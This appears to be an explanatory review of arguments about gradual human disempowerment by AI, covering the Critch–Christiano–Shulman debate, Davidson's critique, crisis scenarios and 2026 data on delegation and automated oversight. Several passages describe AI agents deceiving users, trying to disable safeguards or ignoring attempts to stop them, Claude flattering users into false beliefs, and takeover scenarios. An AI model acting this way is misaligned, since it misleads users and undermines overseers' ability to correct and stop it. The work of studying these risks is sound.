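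Depending on the state for money doesn't always make a group powerless. Retired people in many democracies live largely on public pensions, which politicians are afraid to cut. But retirees have votes and working relatives, and the officials who administer their pensions expect to retire one day. Redistribution would be much less risky in a country where people still staffed the government and elections still changed what it did. Kulveit and colleagues worry that automation would weaken these protections at about the same time as it took away people's wages.

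They call the risk substantial but don't estimate how likely it is. In 2024 Critch, whom they quote, gave a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. Tom Davidson, Tyler Cowen and others have disputed the argument. The risk they describe doesn't require a final shock, unlike Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" risk, in which slow damage builds up until some event triggers a collapse.

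### What the figures from 2026 measure

The argument was mostly a forecast when Kulveit and colleagues made it. There is now more evidence about how much people delegate to AI, but most published figures measure only use. Widespread use doesn't establish that AI has replaced workers, or that people can no longer change or stop what AI does, which is the loss of control that concerns Kulveit and colleagues.

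Anthropic probably gives the most detailed account of any company. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures measure use, but the second also has implications for control. An engineer who spent as many hours reading code as before would have about a forty-fifth as much time for each line. Presumably AI does much of the checking, or people leave a lot of the code unread.

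Anthropic also estimates that Claude directed 26% of its AI research in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report from September 2026. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. The 26% figure shows that people handed over some of the direction of the work as well as the labour, but not that they couldn't take it back or that anyone lost a job.

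There are reasons to expect the share to grow. In an experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude chose what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Competition is another reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing to mean that it will lose to rivals unless AI can take over improving AI. This closely resembles the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe, though a company raising money has its own reasons to tell investors that its plan is essential.

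The figures closest to measuring control concern oversight. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company screened each action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000 in total. People could not have examined a billion decisions by hand, so the screening must be largely automated. The count leaves out any harmful actions that the screening missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that existing data may not show whether oversight can keep up as AI research accelerates, and proposes tracking incidents in which AI systems subvert it.

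Outside Anthropic, people seem to keep more control over what the AI works on. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. In a typical session, people decided most of what to do and Claude decided most of how to do it. More expert users got Claude to do more work per instruction. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a study by a Stanford laboratory, which had access to summaries of roughly 250,000 conversations. In over half of them, people delegated work that affected others or would be hard to undo, but they set the direction in nearly three quarters. Both studies measure how people use AI and divide decisions with it in individual conversations, so they don't show whether a firm could still manage if it switched the AI off.

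AI use is also spreading through other kinds of work. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that workers in 49% of jobs could use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025. That figure measures use rather than replacement, and a worker who uses AI for a quarter of the job may become more valuable to an employer, at least for now.

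The call-centre industry kept growing in the Philippines, one of its main locations, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, even though chatbots can answer many routine questions. Chatbots could still be replacing workers elsewhere, because companies can cut jobs in rich countries while moving some of the remaining work to cheaper ones. Evidence from one industry couldn't settle the question anyway, because the argument depends on a large fall in labour's share of the whole economy.

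Utah authorities have approved a pilot that reduces human supervision on a schedule. It lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and after that the system can renew prescriptions without a physician approving each one.

The pilot measures a planned transfer of control, and so far the state could easily end it. The schedule is a sensible way to catch common mistakes, but it would probably miss rare ones. If the system made a serious mistake in one renewal in 1,000, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250. That risk may be acceptable for drugs a patient already takes, but an official asked to approve a riskier use could then cite a clean record. A particular person would still decide each approval, even if nobody ever decided that AI should take over prescribing.

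### Losing control in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of any study to measuring disempowerment itself, though it looks at individuals instead of institutions. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and the other two also worked on "Gradual Disempowerment".

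They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade this person that the land is just scrub, or pressure them to rank economic growth above conservation. Or the person might understand the situation and care about the forest, but ask an AI to write a public comment that turns out not to reflect their views.

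A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

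Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). For actions, the rate was about one in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. The usual problem was that Claude flattered users by confirming what they already believed, including that a conspiracy was targeting them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

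Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% had acted in a way that seemed to go against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then immediately regretted it and said it hadn't sounded like them. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret something don't always return to say so. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, which would be especially hard to detect in a transcript.

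Of all the data from this period, these rates come closest to measuring a loss of control, but they concern people's control over their own beliefs and actions, not their influence over an economy or a government. The study's definition deliberately allows for someone who thinks clearly and acts on their values but has no power. Sharma and colleagues suggest how these two kinds of loss might be connected. Before AI competes with people on its own, teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people working without it. If the people in those teams mostly approve whatever the AI produces, important work could stop reflecting human values while humans are still officially doing it.

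The low rates suggest that this was not happening on a large scale in December 2025, at least among Claude's consumer users. But among conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. The users who gave feedback may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its models to earn immediate approval could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse while its customers seemed pleased.

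## Whether aligned AI would prevent these failures

The main dispute about agentless stories is whether competition or dependence on machines could disempower humanity even if every AI system faithfully served the person or organisation that owned it. A similar distinction, between what people ask for and what they want, may explain why some Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study immediately regretted sending a partner a message the AI had written at their request.

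Critch thinks these failures could happen even if each AI system were aligned with its operator. Christiano and Shulman mostly disagree, and they argued with him at length in 2021 in the comments on his post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Much of the later argument about "Gradual Disempowerment" builds on that exchange.

### Why the shareholders lose everything

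Christiano was puzzled that the shareholders in Critch's production web die along with everyone else. He argued that a company run by intent-aligned AI would automate as fast as its rivals, trade with the same partners and produce just as efficiently, but would use the proceeds to benefit its shareholders. If farmland and oxygen were running out, an intent-aligned AI would work as hard to secure them for its owners as it works to secure electricity. It would also warn the board that the whole industry was heading for disaster. Christiano concluded that systems which do none of this are already misaligned. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, read the story the same way.

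Critch answered by describing how a company might drift away from what its directors care about while its automated chief executive obeys them at each step. At first the AI meets the directors regularly, and they correct it where it has misunderstood them. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to carry on without meeting them. It warns that it will follow their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but the boards don't reach an agreement, and antitrust law makes one harder to reach.

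Christiano agreed that an aligned system might bargain badly, but didn't accept that this one was aligned. An AI that behaves well only when someone can check, and knows that its actions will kill its owner, is a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

Another commenter suggested that the two men were imagining different kinds of meeting. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, it was probably only slightly misaligned, and the boards are forgoing an easy correction to save time. But if correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, the AI was badly misaligned all along.

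Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. He pointed out that one raised to the millionth power is still one, but 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is not. The second number is effectively zero, and even 0.9999 raised to the 10,000th power is only about 0.37. So if each decision took away a ten-thousandth of people's remaining influence, they would eventually have almost none. This holds only if the losses accumulate without being reversed. An AI that is trying to help has a reason to look for its own mistakes, so a nearly aligned system might bring itself closer to full alignment. Critch considered this possibility but doubted that many systems would start close enough to do so.

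Two nearly aligned systems could also do great damage to each other's owners. One commenter imagined a pair of AIs that each put 90% of their weight on human values and 10% on controlling resources. Suppose, using invented numbers, that either AI can seize 10 units of resources from the other, and each seizure does people one unit of harm. If the other AI holds back, seizing is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, while holding back is worth 0. If the other AI seizes, seizing too is worth −1.8, because the resources cancel out and people suffer twice, while holding back is worth −1.9. Both therefore seize and get −1.8, although both would have preferred a truce, which is worth 0.

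A little more alignment would be enough here, since an AI that put only 9% of its weight on resources would hold back. The threshold depends on the stakes. With 100 units to seize instead of 10, the weight would have to be below about 1%. This supports both Critch's view that a level of alignment that works in one setting may fail under fiercer competition and Christiano's view that better alignment fixes the problem. The example also makes both AIs surprisingly bad at striking deals, which would handicap systems that are supposed to be good at acquiring resources.

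### What it costs to look after people

Critch expects that firms and AIs whose only aim is to acquire more will outcompete those that spend something on people. Christiano replied that this would happen very slowly. In his example, someone who saves 95% when the average is 99% loses about half their share of the world by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

The answer depends on how saving turns into growth. In a simple model, a person's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income they save. If average wealth grows by a factor of 10,000, the wealth of someone who saves a fraction *s* grows by a factor of 10,000 raised to the power *s*/0.99. Someone who saves 95% therefore grows their wealth by a factor of about 6,900 and keeps 69% of their original share. Someone who saves about 92% loses half of theirs.

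Christiano's figure fits a harsher model, in which people save a fraction of their whole fortune in each round of growth and consume the rest. If one person saves 95% while the others save 99%, the 95% saver's share of wealth shrinks by about 4% per round, because 0.95/0.99 is about 0.96. That share halves in 17 rounds, so the economy would have to grow by about 72% per round to grow 10,000-fold in that time. If the economy doubled every round instead, 10,000-fold growth would take about 13 rounds, and the saver would keep 58% of their original share.

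| Fraction saved | Share kept, saving from income | Final wealth as a multiple of the start | Share kept, saving from whole fortune over 17 rounds | Final wealth as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 |
| 95% | 69% | 6,900 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300 | 20% | 2,000 |
| 50% | 1% | 105 | 0.001% | 0.09 |

For someone who saves 95%, Christiano's conclusion holds in both models: they lose some influence but become thousands of times richer. But someone who saves half becomes 105 times richer in the first model while keeping 1% of their influence, which is relative disempowerment. In the second model, they end up poorer than they began.

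Christiano would say that supporting people doesn't require so much spending. Once the economy has grown 10,000-fold, one ten-thousandth of it would match everything the world spends today. But after only tenfold growth, matching it would take a tenth of the economy. Critch agreed that supporting people would be cheap in the long run, but he worried that those who ignored human values would have an advantage early on, while several powers were still competing.

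These figures assume that property is secure. An owner with a 5% risk of losing everything in each of the 13 doublings would have about an even chance of keeping anything. Christiano noted that war has typically redistributed wealth much faster than differences in saving do. The figures also assume that AI is obedient. If the system managing a 99% saver's money quietly diverts half of what they mean to reinvest, they keep 1% of their share, like the person who saves half. So the calculation is a good answer to the claim that competition alone would quickly ruin anyone who cares about people, but it depends on obedient AI.

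### Honest advisers

Shulman argued that governments have the power to stop the process. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These governments regulate companies, and invade small countries, for reasons far less serious than human extinction. AI advisers honest enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe would tell leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill them and everyone else.

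Shulman expected reasonably effective intent alignment to remove most of the risk. He thought the superpowers' leaders would act out of self-preservation, as they have in avoiding nuclear war. They would be few enough to make a bargain feasible, and they could make large sacrifices while staying ahead of smaller countries. More risk might remain if AI let small countries or firms match the superpowers' weapons before the superpowers could prevent it.

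The argument works well against stories in which everybody dies, because leaders then have the same interest as everyone else. It is much weaker against stories in which people are harmed but their leaders remain comfortable.

Another commenter replied with a version of the flash war that needs neither reckless leaders nor badly misaligned AI. Two governments hand military decisions to systems they wrongly believe are expert strategists. The systems, trying to help, recommend committing to immediate retaliation. Something triggers the commitments, and the fighting moves too fast for people to intervene. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly delegate so much to systems so bad at the job. He argued that an AI that could launch nuclear weapons without human direction should also be able to forecast how likely the arrangement was to end in disaster. The commenter answered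 that leaders might see a system outperform people at most tasks and assume it was good at this one too. Once a war had begun, they might also be afraid to overrule it.

An intent-aligned AI can still be incompetent, so this is an exception to Shulman's argument. How much the exception matters depends on how well the systems have been tested. The commenter suggested that leaders might judge the systems correctly only if researchers had already built good simulations of how AIs behave in conflicts.

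Other readers asked why aligned AIs wouldn't work out how to cooperate. For example, many automated chief executives might independently bring their boards the same warning and a draft agreement. Critch replied that the parts of each society devoted to production might cooperate with one another better than the societies themselves did. Suppose two rival countries both want to preserve human values, but one develops a business culture focused only on efficiency. That country pulls ahead, and the other copies the culture to keep up. By the time leaders see the danger, they have too little power to suppress the culture.

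Christiano asked why the efficient culture would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can invest for influence too. He also wanted a concrete example of the cooperation. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose money, so competition would tend to eliminate firms that did so. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both benefited, but he and Christiano did not settle the matter. The production web account still needs such an example, because without one it explains the firms' high output better than it explains why their owners would get nothing.

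### Critch's odds in 2021 and 2024

During the exchange, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century by steadily giving up control over their technology. He estimated at most about a 3% chance of a single power taking over the world. He had lowered both estimates significantly over about three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss such outcomes and governments had begun to press for regulation.

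By 2024 Critch was much more pessimistic. His *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) warns of "industrial dehumanization", in which automated industries become able to sustain an economy without people and then destroy what people need to live. He put a 44% chance on this happening between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. He described the 44% as four fifths of the total, which implies a total of about 55%, slightly above the 50% that Kulveit and colleagues quote.

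The two estimates are for somewhat different events. In 2021 Critch described an extinction nobody wanted, whereas in 2024 he expected extinction because a significant and increasingly powerful fraction of people would be okay with it. Honest advisers can't do much about leaders who hear the warning and don't mind, so the later view partly avoids Shulman's objection. It also makes the story less agentless, since it depends on what powerful people are willing to accept.

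### Disempowered by AI, or ruled by a few people

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that institutions that no longer need people may stop serving most of them, but he doubts that everybody would lose power. He finds the story convincing only when it depends on misaligned AI or ends with a small group of people in charge. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

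Davidson argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have their AIs invest for them. Even if AIs could earn wages, running more of them would be so easy that competition would push their pay down to the cost of their computing, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could tax any pay above that cost.

One of the paper's authors replied that, by this argument, companies could never grow either, since competition pushes down their profits too. In practice some companies find an advantage, reinvest and pull further ahead, and some AIs might do the same. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, though he expected them to come close.

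The authors also doubted that ownership would protect people, because most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But another reader pointed out that the same rules would probably exclude most AIs. The rules would then mainly favour the few people with access, which fits Davidson's prediction better than the authors' own.

Kulveit's reply about property rights was stronger. Owners depend on the state to enforce their rights, and people who live on redistributed income depend on it to collect taxes. Davidson asked why people would depend on the state more than they do today. A co-author answered that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner may starve without a pension.

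#### The king's revenue

Kulveit doubted that formal power would continue to give people actual control. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from around the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over these duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he now has very little say over them. Human shareholders might likewise receive enormous incomes on paper but have little influence over how the money is used.

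A reader objected that English kings first lost power by force, not through a quiet drift. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and opponents overthrew James II. Later kings gave up what remained knowing what had happened to others. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover in a few countries, followed by surrender elsewhere. The same reader allowed that persuasion had helped too. The French court read Voltaire because he was wittier than the aristocracy's defenders, and AIs that wrote better than people might similarly persuade their readers to give up power. But if AI made good writing easier to produce, opponents of the change could write engaging work too.

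Davidson also asked how the American and Chinese presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose control, given that there are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and aligned AI could warn them. Kulveit answered that the people nominally in charge of large institutions often serve the institution more than they direct it. He asked whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the state as a whole, human officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it obeyed the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and citizens and much of the state would resist.

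Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't see the problem and change the AI's goals. Kulveit's answer would work only if even the people legally in charge could not redirect the AI. Governments have good reasons to build something close to that, because a constitution is supposed to prevent a president from having the power to rewrite every official's goals. So a safeguard that makes dictatorship less likely could make gradual disempowerment more likely. This tradeoff seems a more serious difficulty than the example of the king, and Davidson's reply does not resolve it.

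They also disagreed about culture. Davidson expects people with money to determine which culture succeeds, since AIs will have to make things that people want to buy. Kulveit objected that culture shapes what people want. His example was anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have little money but, he claims, often influence right-wing American discussion. Davidson noted that people would still own the AIs that produced the culture. Their ownership would help only if they cared about more than profit, and clickbait suggests that many don't.

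#### Collusion

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper "one of the smarter arguments I have seen" in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, but was very far from convinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control. He also expected many people to own AI, because developers were already cloning DeepSeek's models very cheaply. He pointed out that an individual would have almost no bargaining power if the rest of society united against them, but that societies hardly ever do this. He thought AIs in China and America were unlikely to collude much either, so he expected checks and balances to last.

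Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on collusion, however, because employers can stop needing workers, and data-centre companies can price people out of land, while competing fiercely with one another. Cowen's point about ownership is more relevant, since people who owned productive AI would have an income and something to withhold in a dispute. But cheap copies of a model may not give people much of either, because the computers that run the models are expensive.

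### Would anyone take the advice?

In the comments on the forum post that announced the paper, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a version of Shulman's argument that relies more on self-interest. He argued that shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their power, so if they can consult an honest AI and it predicts that a new structure will lead to humans losing control, they will choose a different one. They don't need an agreement with their rivals to do this. Greenblatt accepted that conflict might kill many people and that power might become extremely unequal, but he doubted that AIs would end up with the power if their owners had aligned them.

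One of the paper's authors answered by describing a race between two groups. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible within a week. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its human members must stay in charge. The first group will be more powerful at the end of the week, and if only the more powerful group survives, the survivors will be people who have given up control. Greenblatt asked why only one group would survive. He also thought that staying in charge would set the second group back only once, after which it could compete on equal terms, while the author seemed to expect a disadvantage that never ended.

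In the savings model, a group that gives up 10% of its wealth once to stay in charge keeps 90% of its original share however long growth continues. If staying in charge instead reduces its growth rate by 10%, its share falls to 40% of the original after the economy has grown 10,000-fold, and to 16% after another 10,000-fold. Real oversight has some continuing costs, but where it is largely automated, as Anthropic's screening of its agents must be, they may be very small compared with the value of the agents' work.

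Another commenter granted that coordination could fail but couldn't see how things would go so badly wrong if AIs told no outrageous lies and had no strong legal rights, and if the great powers avoided a global war. The commenter asked why a politician wouldn't win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the country built gold statues of AI gods. One of the paper's authors replied that AIs could gain decision-making power in practice without legal rights, and that much of the harm would come from many companies at once, so one chief executive who stopped would make little difference. The commenter asked for a simple story in which each step was plausible and AIs, rather than dictators or shareholders, ended up in power.

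Davidson tried to write a scenario in which about 20 leading developers and hundreds of smaller companies sell AIs that don't seek power but aren't fully aligned. These AIs give their users an advantage over other people while directing more and more of the economy towards things that no human values. Users adopt beliefs that justify this and buy AIs that play down the danger. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AIs that keep more than 99% of the benefit for the AIs' own purposes.

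Governments in this story can't agree to stop because they can't verify a deal. One country's AI would have to inspect the other's training data and code, but the other country fears that the AI would pass on its secrets. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought such a large change in culture unlikely. The story also relies on misaligned AI. He sketched another version that doesn't, in which companies know how to build truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, which is some evidence that customers might prefer flattering AI.

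#### Wisdom

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the same forum discussion that an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't make them wiser. People may want to survive, but they may also want to keep their present beliefs, avoid a quarrel, or not think about the problem. An AI can respect those wishes and still leave them worse off. It could instead prioritize what people would want on reflection, but then the wisdom would come from its developers, and people would have less say over what the AI did.

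Byrnes also pointed out that a few wise people may not be enough. If half of the relevant leaders let their AIs negotiate an end to a race and the other half refuse, the race continues. This is a problem for Shulman's argument, which depends on nearly every major government listening. Greenblatt's argument avoids this problem because it depends only on some people protecting their own positions, but those people might have no interest in protecting anybody else.

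Some people might understand the warning and still make a bad bargain. One of the paper's authors imagined a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI takes over and does as it likes. Each person who takes such a deal makes it harder for others to refuse, because they have to compete with that person in the meantime. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* quotes an earlier example in which Bob gets a great business and his AI gets the future. Davidson thought such cases involved misalignment, since the leader could have handed over to an AI that represented the leader's interests. The author replied that people might knowingly choose a less faithful AI if it gave them more now.

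#### Passing the problem on

Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025) describes two ways people respond to the argument. In the shell game, they defend each system by pointing to another. They say the state will tax the automated economy, voters will control the state, and a healthy culture will keep voters well informed, but AI may be weakening all of these at once. In a flinch, someone starts to consider the problem and then turns to a more familiar one. One reader objected that people sometimes think about consequences and act against their immediate incentives.

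The argument wouldn't be correct just because critics shy away from it. But it is fair to check proposed solutions, including Davidson's, for the shell game. Davidson suggested that the state could tax AI, give everyone a lump sum, and require them to invest it and live on the interest. Their income would no longer depend on yearly redistribution, but it would still depend on the state enforcing their property rights, so the plan reduces the burden on the state without removing it.

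Davidson also thinks much of the work can wait. A slow process would give people time to see what was going wrong, and in the meantime millions of AIs doing research, thinking over 100 times as fast as humans, could improve alignment. He doubts that AI would stay only moderately aligned for years, as the story seems to require. His argument is a good reason to expect some technical problems to become easier, provided the AIs aren't sabotaging the work, but a weaker reason to postpone decisions about who controls armies or taxes. People may have less power to change those arrangements by the time the need is obvious.

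### The premises that divide them

Rohin Shah, who summarised Critch's post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the production web needed both misaligned AI and a failure to coordinate, so fixing either would make it implausible. Critch agreed. The remaining dispute is partly about how much "aligned" covers. For Kulveit, an AI is aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. Christiano and Shulman also expect an aligned AI to warn its owner of disaster. An AI that met their standard would prevent more of these failures, but only if people built it, sold it and listened to it.

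The sides also disagree about whether human control brings a small, one-time disadvantage or one that compounds, and about whether powerful people direct their institutions or mostly serve them. Companies could provide evidence on the first question by measuring how much speed they lose by keeping people in charge of important decisions, and whether the loss grows as AI improves.

Finally, Davidson disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about what counts as preventing disempowerment. He thinks the most likely alternative to total disempowerment is a world in which a small number of owners, executives and officials keep control. If he is right, Kulveit and colleagues are wrong that this small group would lose power, but they could still be right about almost everyone else.

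## How slow erosion and sudden crisis can combine

Davidson expects a slow process to give people time to see what is going wrong. That is less reassuring if the process could suddenly speed up. Several writers describe small losses that leave a society too weak to survive a shock it could once have absorbed. Nobody chooses this weakness, but people still have to make decisions when the crisis comes, so these accounts fall between the agentless and the decision-centred ones.

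### Small harms and a large shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. In the decisive one, a superintelligent AI abruptly causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In the accumulative one, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission does little harm but the total may do permanent damage.

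The paper's example of accumulative risk is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to agree on basic facts, and many people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Criminals have learned to take over household devices, such as networked refrigerators, and use them to attack power and communication networks.

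Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust one another, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes as conditions change. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

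Kasirzadeh doesn't identify the attackers, but they could have decided not to attack. That would probably have saved people only for a while, because such a fragile society would still have been exposed to the next attack or financial crash.

Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the story's trigger is a blackout across three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy one. Readers therefore can't tell from the story how much the earlier erosion contributed. A better test would be a blackout like those of 2003 in North America and Europe, from which people recovered within days. If a blackout of that size brought down the world of 2040, the erosion would clearly be to blame.

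Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic. A collapse would be permanent only if something stopped people from rebuilding, such as the influence-seeking systems that survive the breakdown in Christiano's second story.

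### Too many things going wrong at once

The dangerous period in Marius Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) is much shorter, lasting six months to three years. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research but wrote in a personal capacity, used to expect a catastrophe like the one in *What failure looks like*. He came to think a messier one was more likely, though he doesn't say catastrophe is the most likely outcome overall.

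In his scenario, developers can align transformative AI, which can do roughly the work of a top researcher, well enough to make it very useful. But they don't know how to align the superintelligence it will help them build. At least three companies are within six months of each other, and new techniques leak quickly between them. The companies and the armed forces each have partial control, and nobody has a clear plan for when the military should take over.

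Meanwhile, people get used to failures. AI agents regularly deceive their users or try to turn off their safeguards, but they either get caught or don't try to seize much power. Developers keep using them because they are very good at coding. At each stage, the benefits of the current system outweigh its harms, so nobody finds a good reason to stop before the next stage.

Five dangers then grow at about the same time: war, misuse such as an engineered pandemic, a company seizing power, a country seizing power, and an AI that nobody controls. Hobbhahn can't predict which will cause the catastrophe. Each leader's behaviour is understandable given the pressure, and each leader blames somebody else. For example, a company might say the military would never have let it stop.

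A better choice at the last moment could prevent one of these disasters, but the risk of the other four would remain. Suppose each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe during the transition, independently of the others. The total risk would be 41%, and removing one danger would lower it only to 34%. But getting through a crisis may matter more here than in Kasirzadeh's story, because the transition to superintelligence doesn't last long.

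One commenter objected that Hobbhahn had assumed there would be no warning shot, meaning an accident serious enough to change what people do. The commenter thought that with a takeoff this slow, misaligned AI would probably kill people before anyone built superintelligence, and that dozens of deaths in a single incident would be enough of a warning. Hobbhahn replied that by then, even severe loss of life would look small compared with the benefits of AI.

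The commenter pointed out that countries have reacted differently to nuclear accidents. French voters have thought nuclear energy worth the accidents, while German and Italian voters have not. If reactions to AI accidents vary as much, an accident might stop AI development in one country but not in its main rival. That would be a poor warning shot, because the cautious country would soon be under pressure to start again.

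### Failure without a brilliant AI

Kendiukhov (2026), in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, complains that most stories of AI takeover are about whether an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could defeat a reasonably competent civilisation. Kendiukhov would rather ask whether a moderately superhuman AI could defeat a civilisation that is bad at dealing with new threats.

Some real incidents make the question seem fair. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of the reward during a training run. Human raters had been giving very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. A director of alignment at Meta connected an AI agent to her email. It began deleting messages and ignored her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

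In Kendiukhov's most developed example, AI systems work with human sympathisers to develop a deadly virus. The systems are slightly better than people at the relevant science, but the research is slow, and some of it appears on public blogs. The people who are worried have no power, and those in power are busy, think the danger is exaggerated, or are helping. In another example, a company doesn't use an alignment technique because it would raise costs by 2%.

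Almost nothing erodes in this scenario, because the institutions were never good enough. The trigger would be the release of the virus. A sensible choice at almost any earlier point would have prevented it, which makes the story harder to believe. If people had 20 independent opportunities to stop the project, each with only a 10% chance of success, somebody would stop it 88% of the time. A catastrophe is likely only if the opportunities are not independent, perhaps because the same influential people have convinced every agency that there is nothing to worry about.

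A commenter suggested that incompetence might also end AI development before it ended humanity. AI-written code full of security holes could make the internet almost unusable, and nobody would know which chip designs to trust. Chip production might mostly stop, leaving people alive but reliant on paper and ink. This seems plausible for a world of careless hackers and bad software, but the argument is less reassuring about the virus, because it would only have to be released once.

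### How people run out of options

In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025) try to explain why people might not stop a threat when it gets bad enough. They define a disempowerment spiral as a feedback loop in which a threat weakens someone's ability to respond to it. A criminal organisation taking over a city, for example, intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, which makes its next crimes easier.

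A slow threat may make it harder for people to understand it, act on it, or cooperate against it. It can also leave them open to unrelated dangers. HIV, for example, destroys the immune system, and patients then die of infections that would otherwise have been minor.

People usually lose the ability to stop a spiral long before they lose all their power. Suppose a city has 100 detectives and needs 20 of them to break up a gang. Every month the gang grows enough that the city needs 10 more detectives, and it bribes or frightens away 5. After five months the city has 75 detectives and needs 70, so it can still break up the gang. A month later it has 70 and needs 80. It can no longer succeed, even though it still has most of its detectives and won't lose the last one for another 14 months.

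This is why Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt think endgames matter less than they appear to. A spiral doesn't need a dramatic trigger. Ordinary police work in the city's second month would have been enough to stop the spiral, but by the last month even a brave decision would have achieved nothing.

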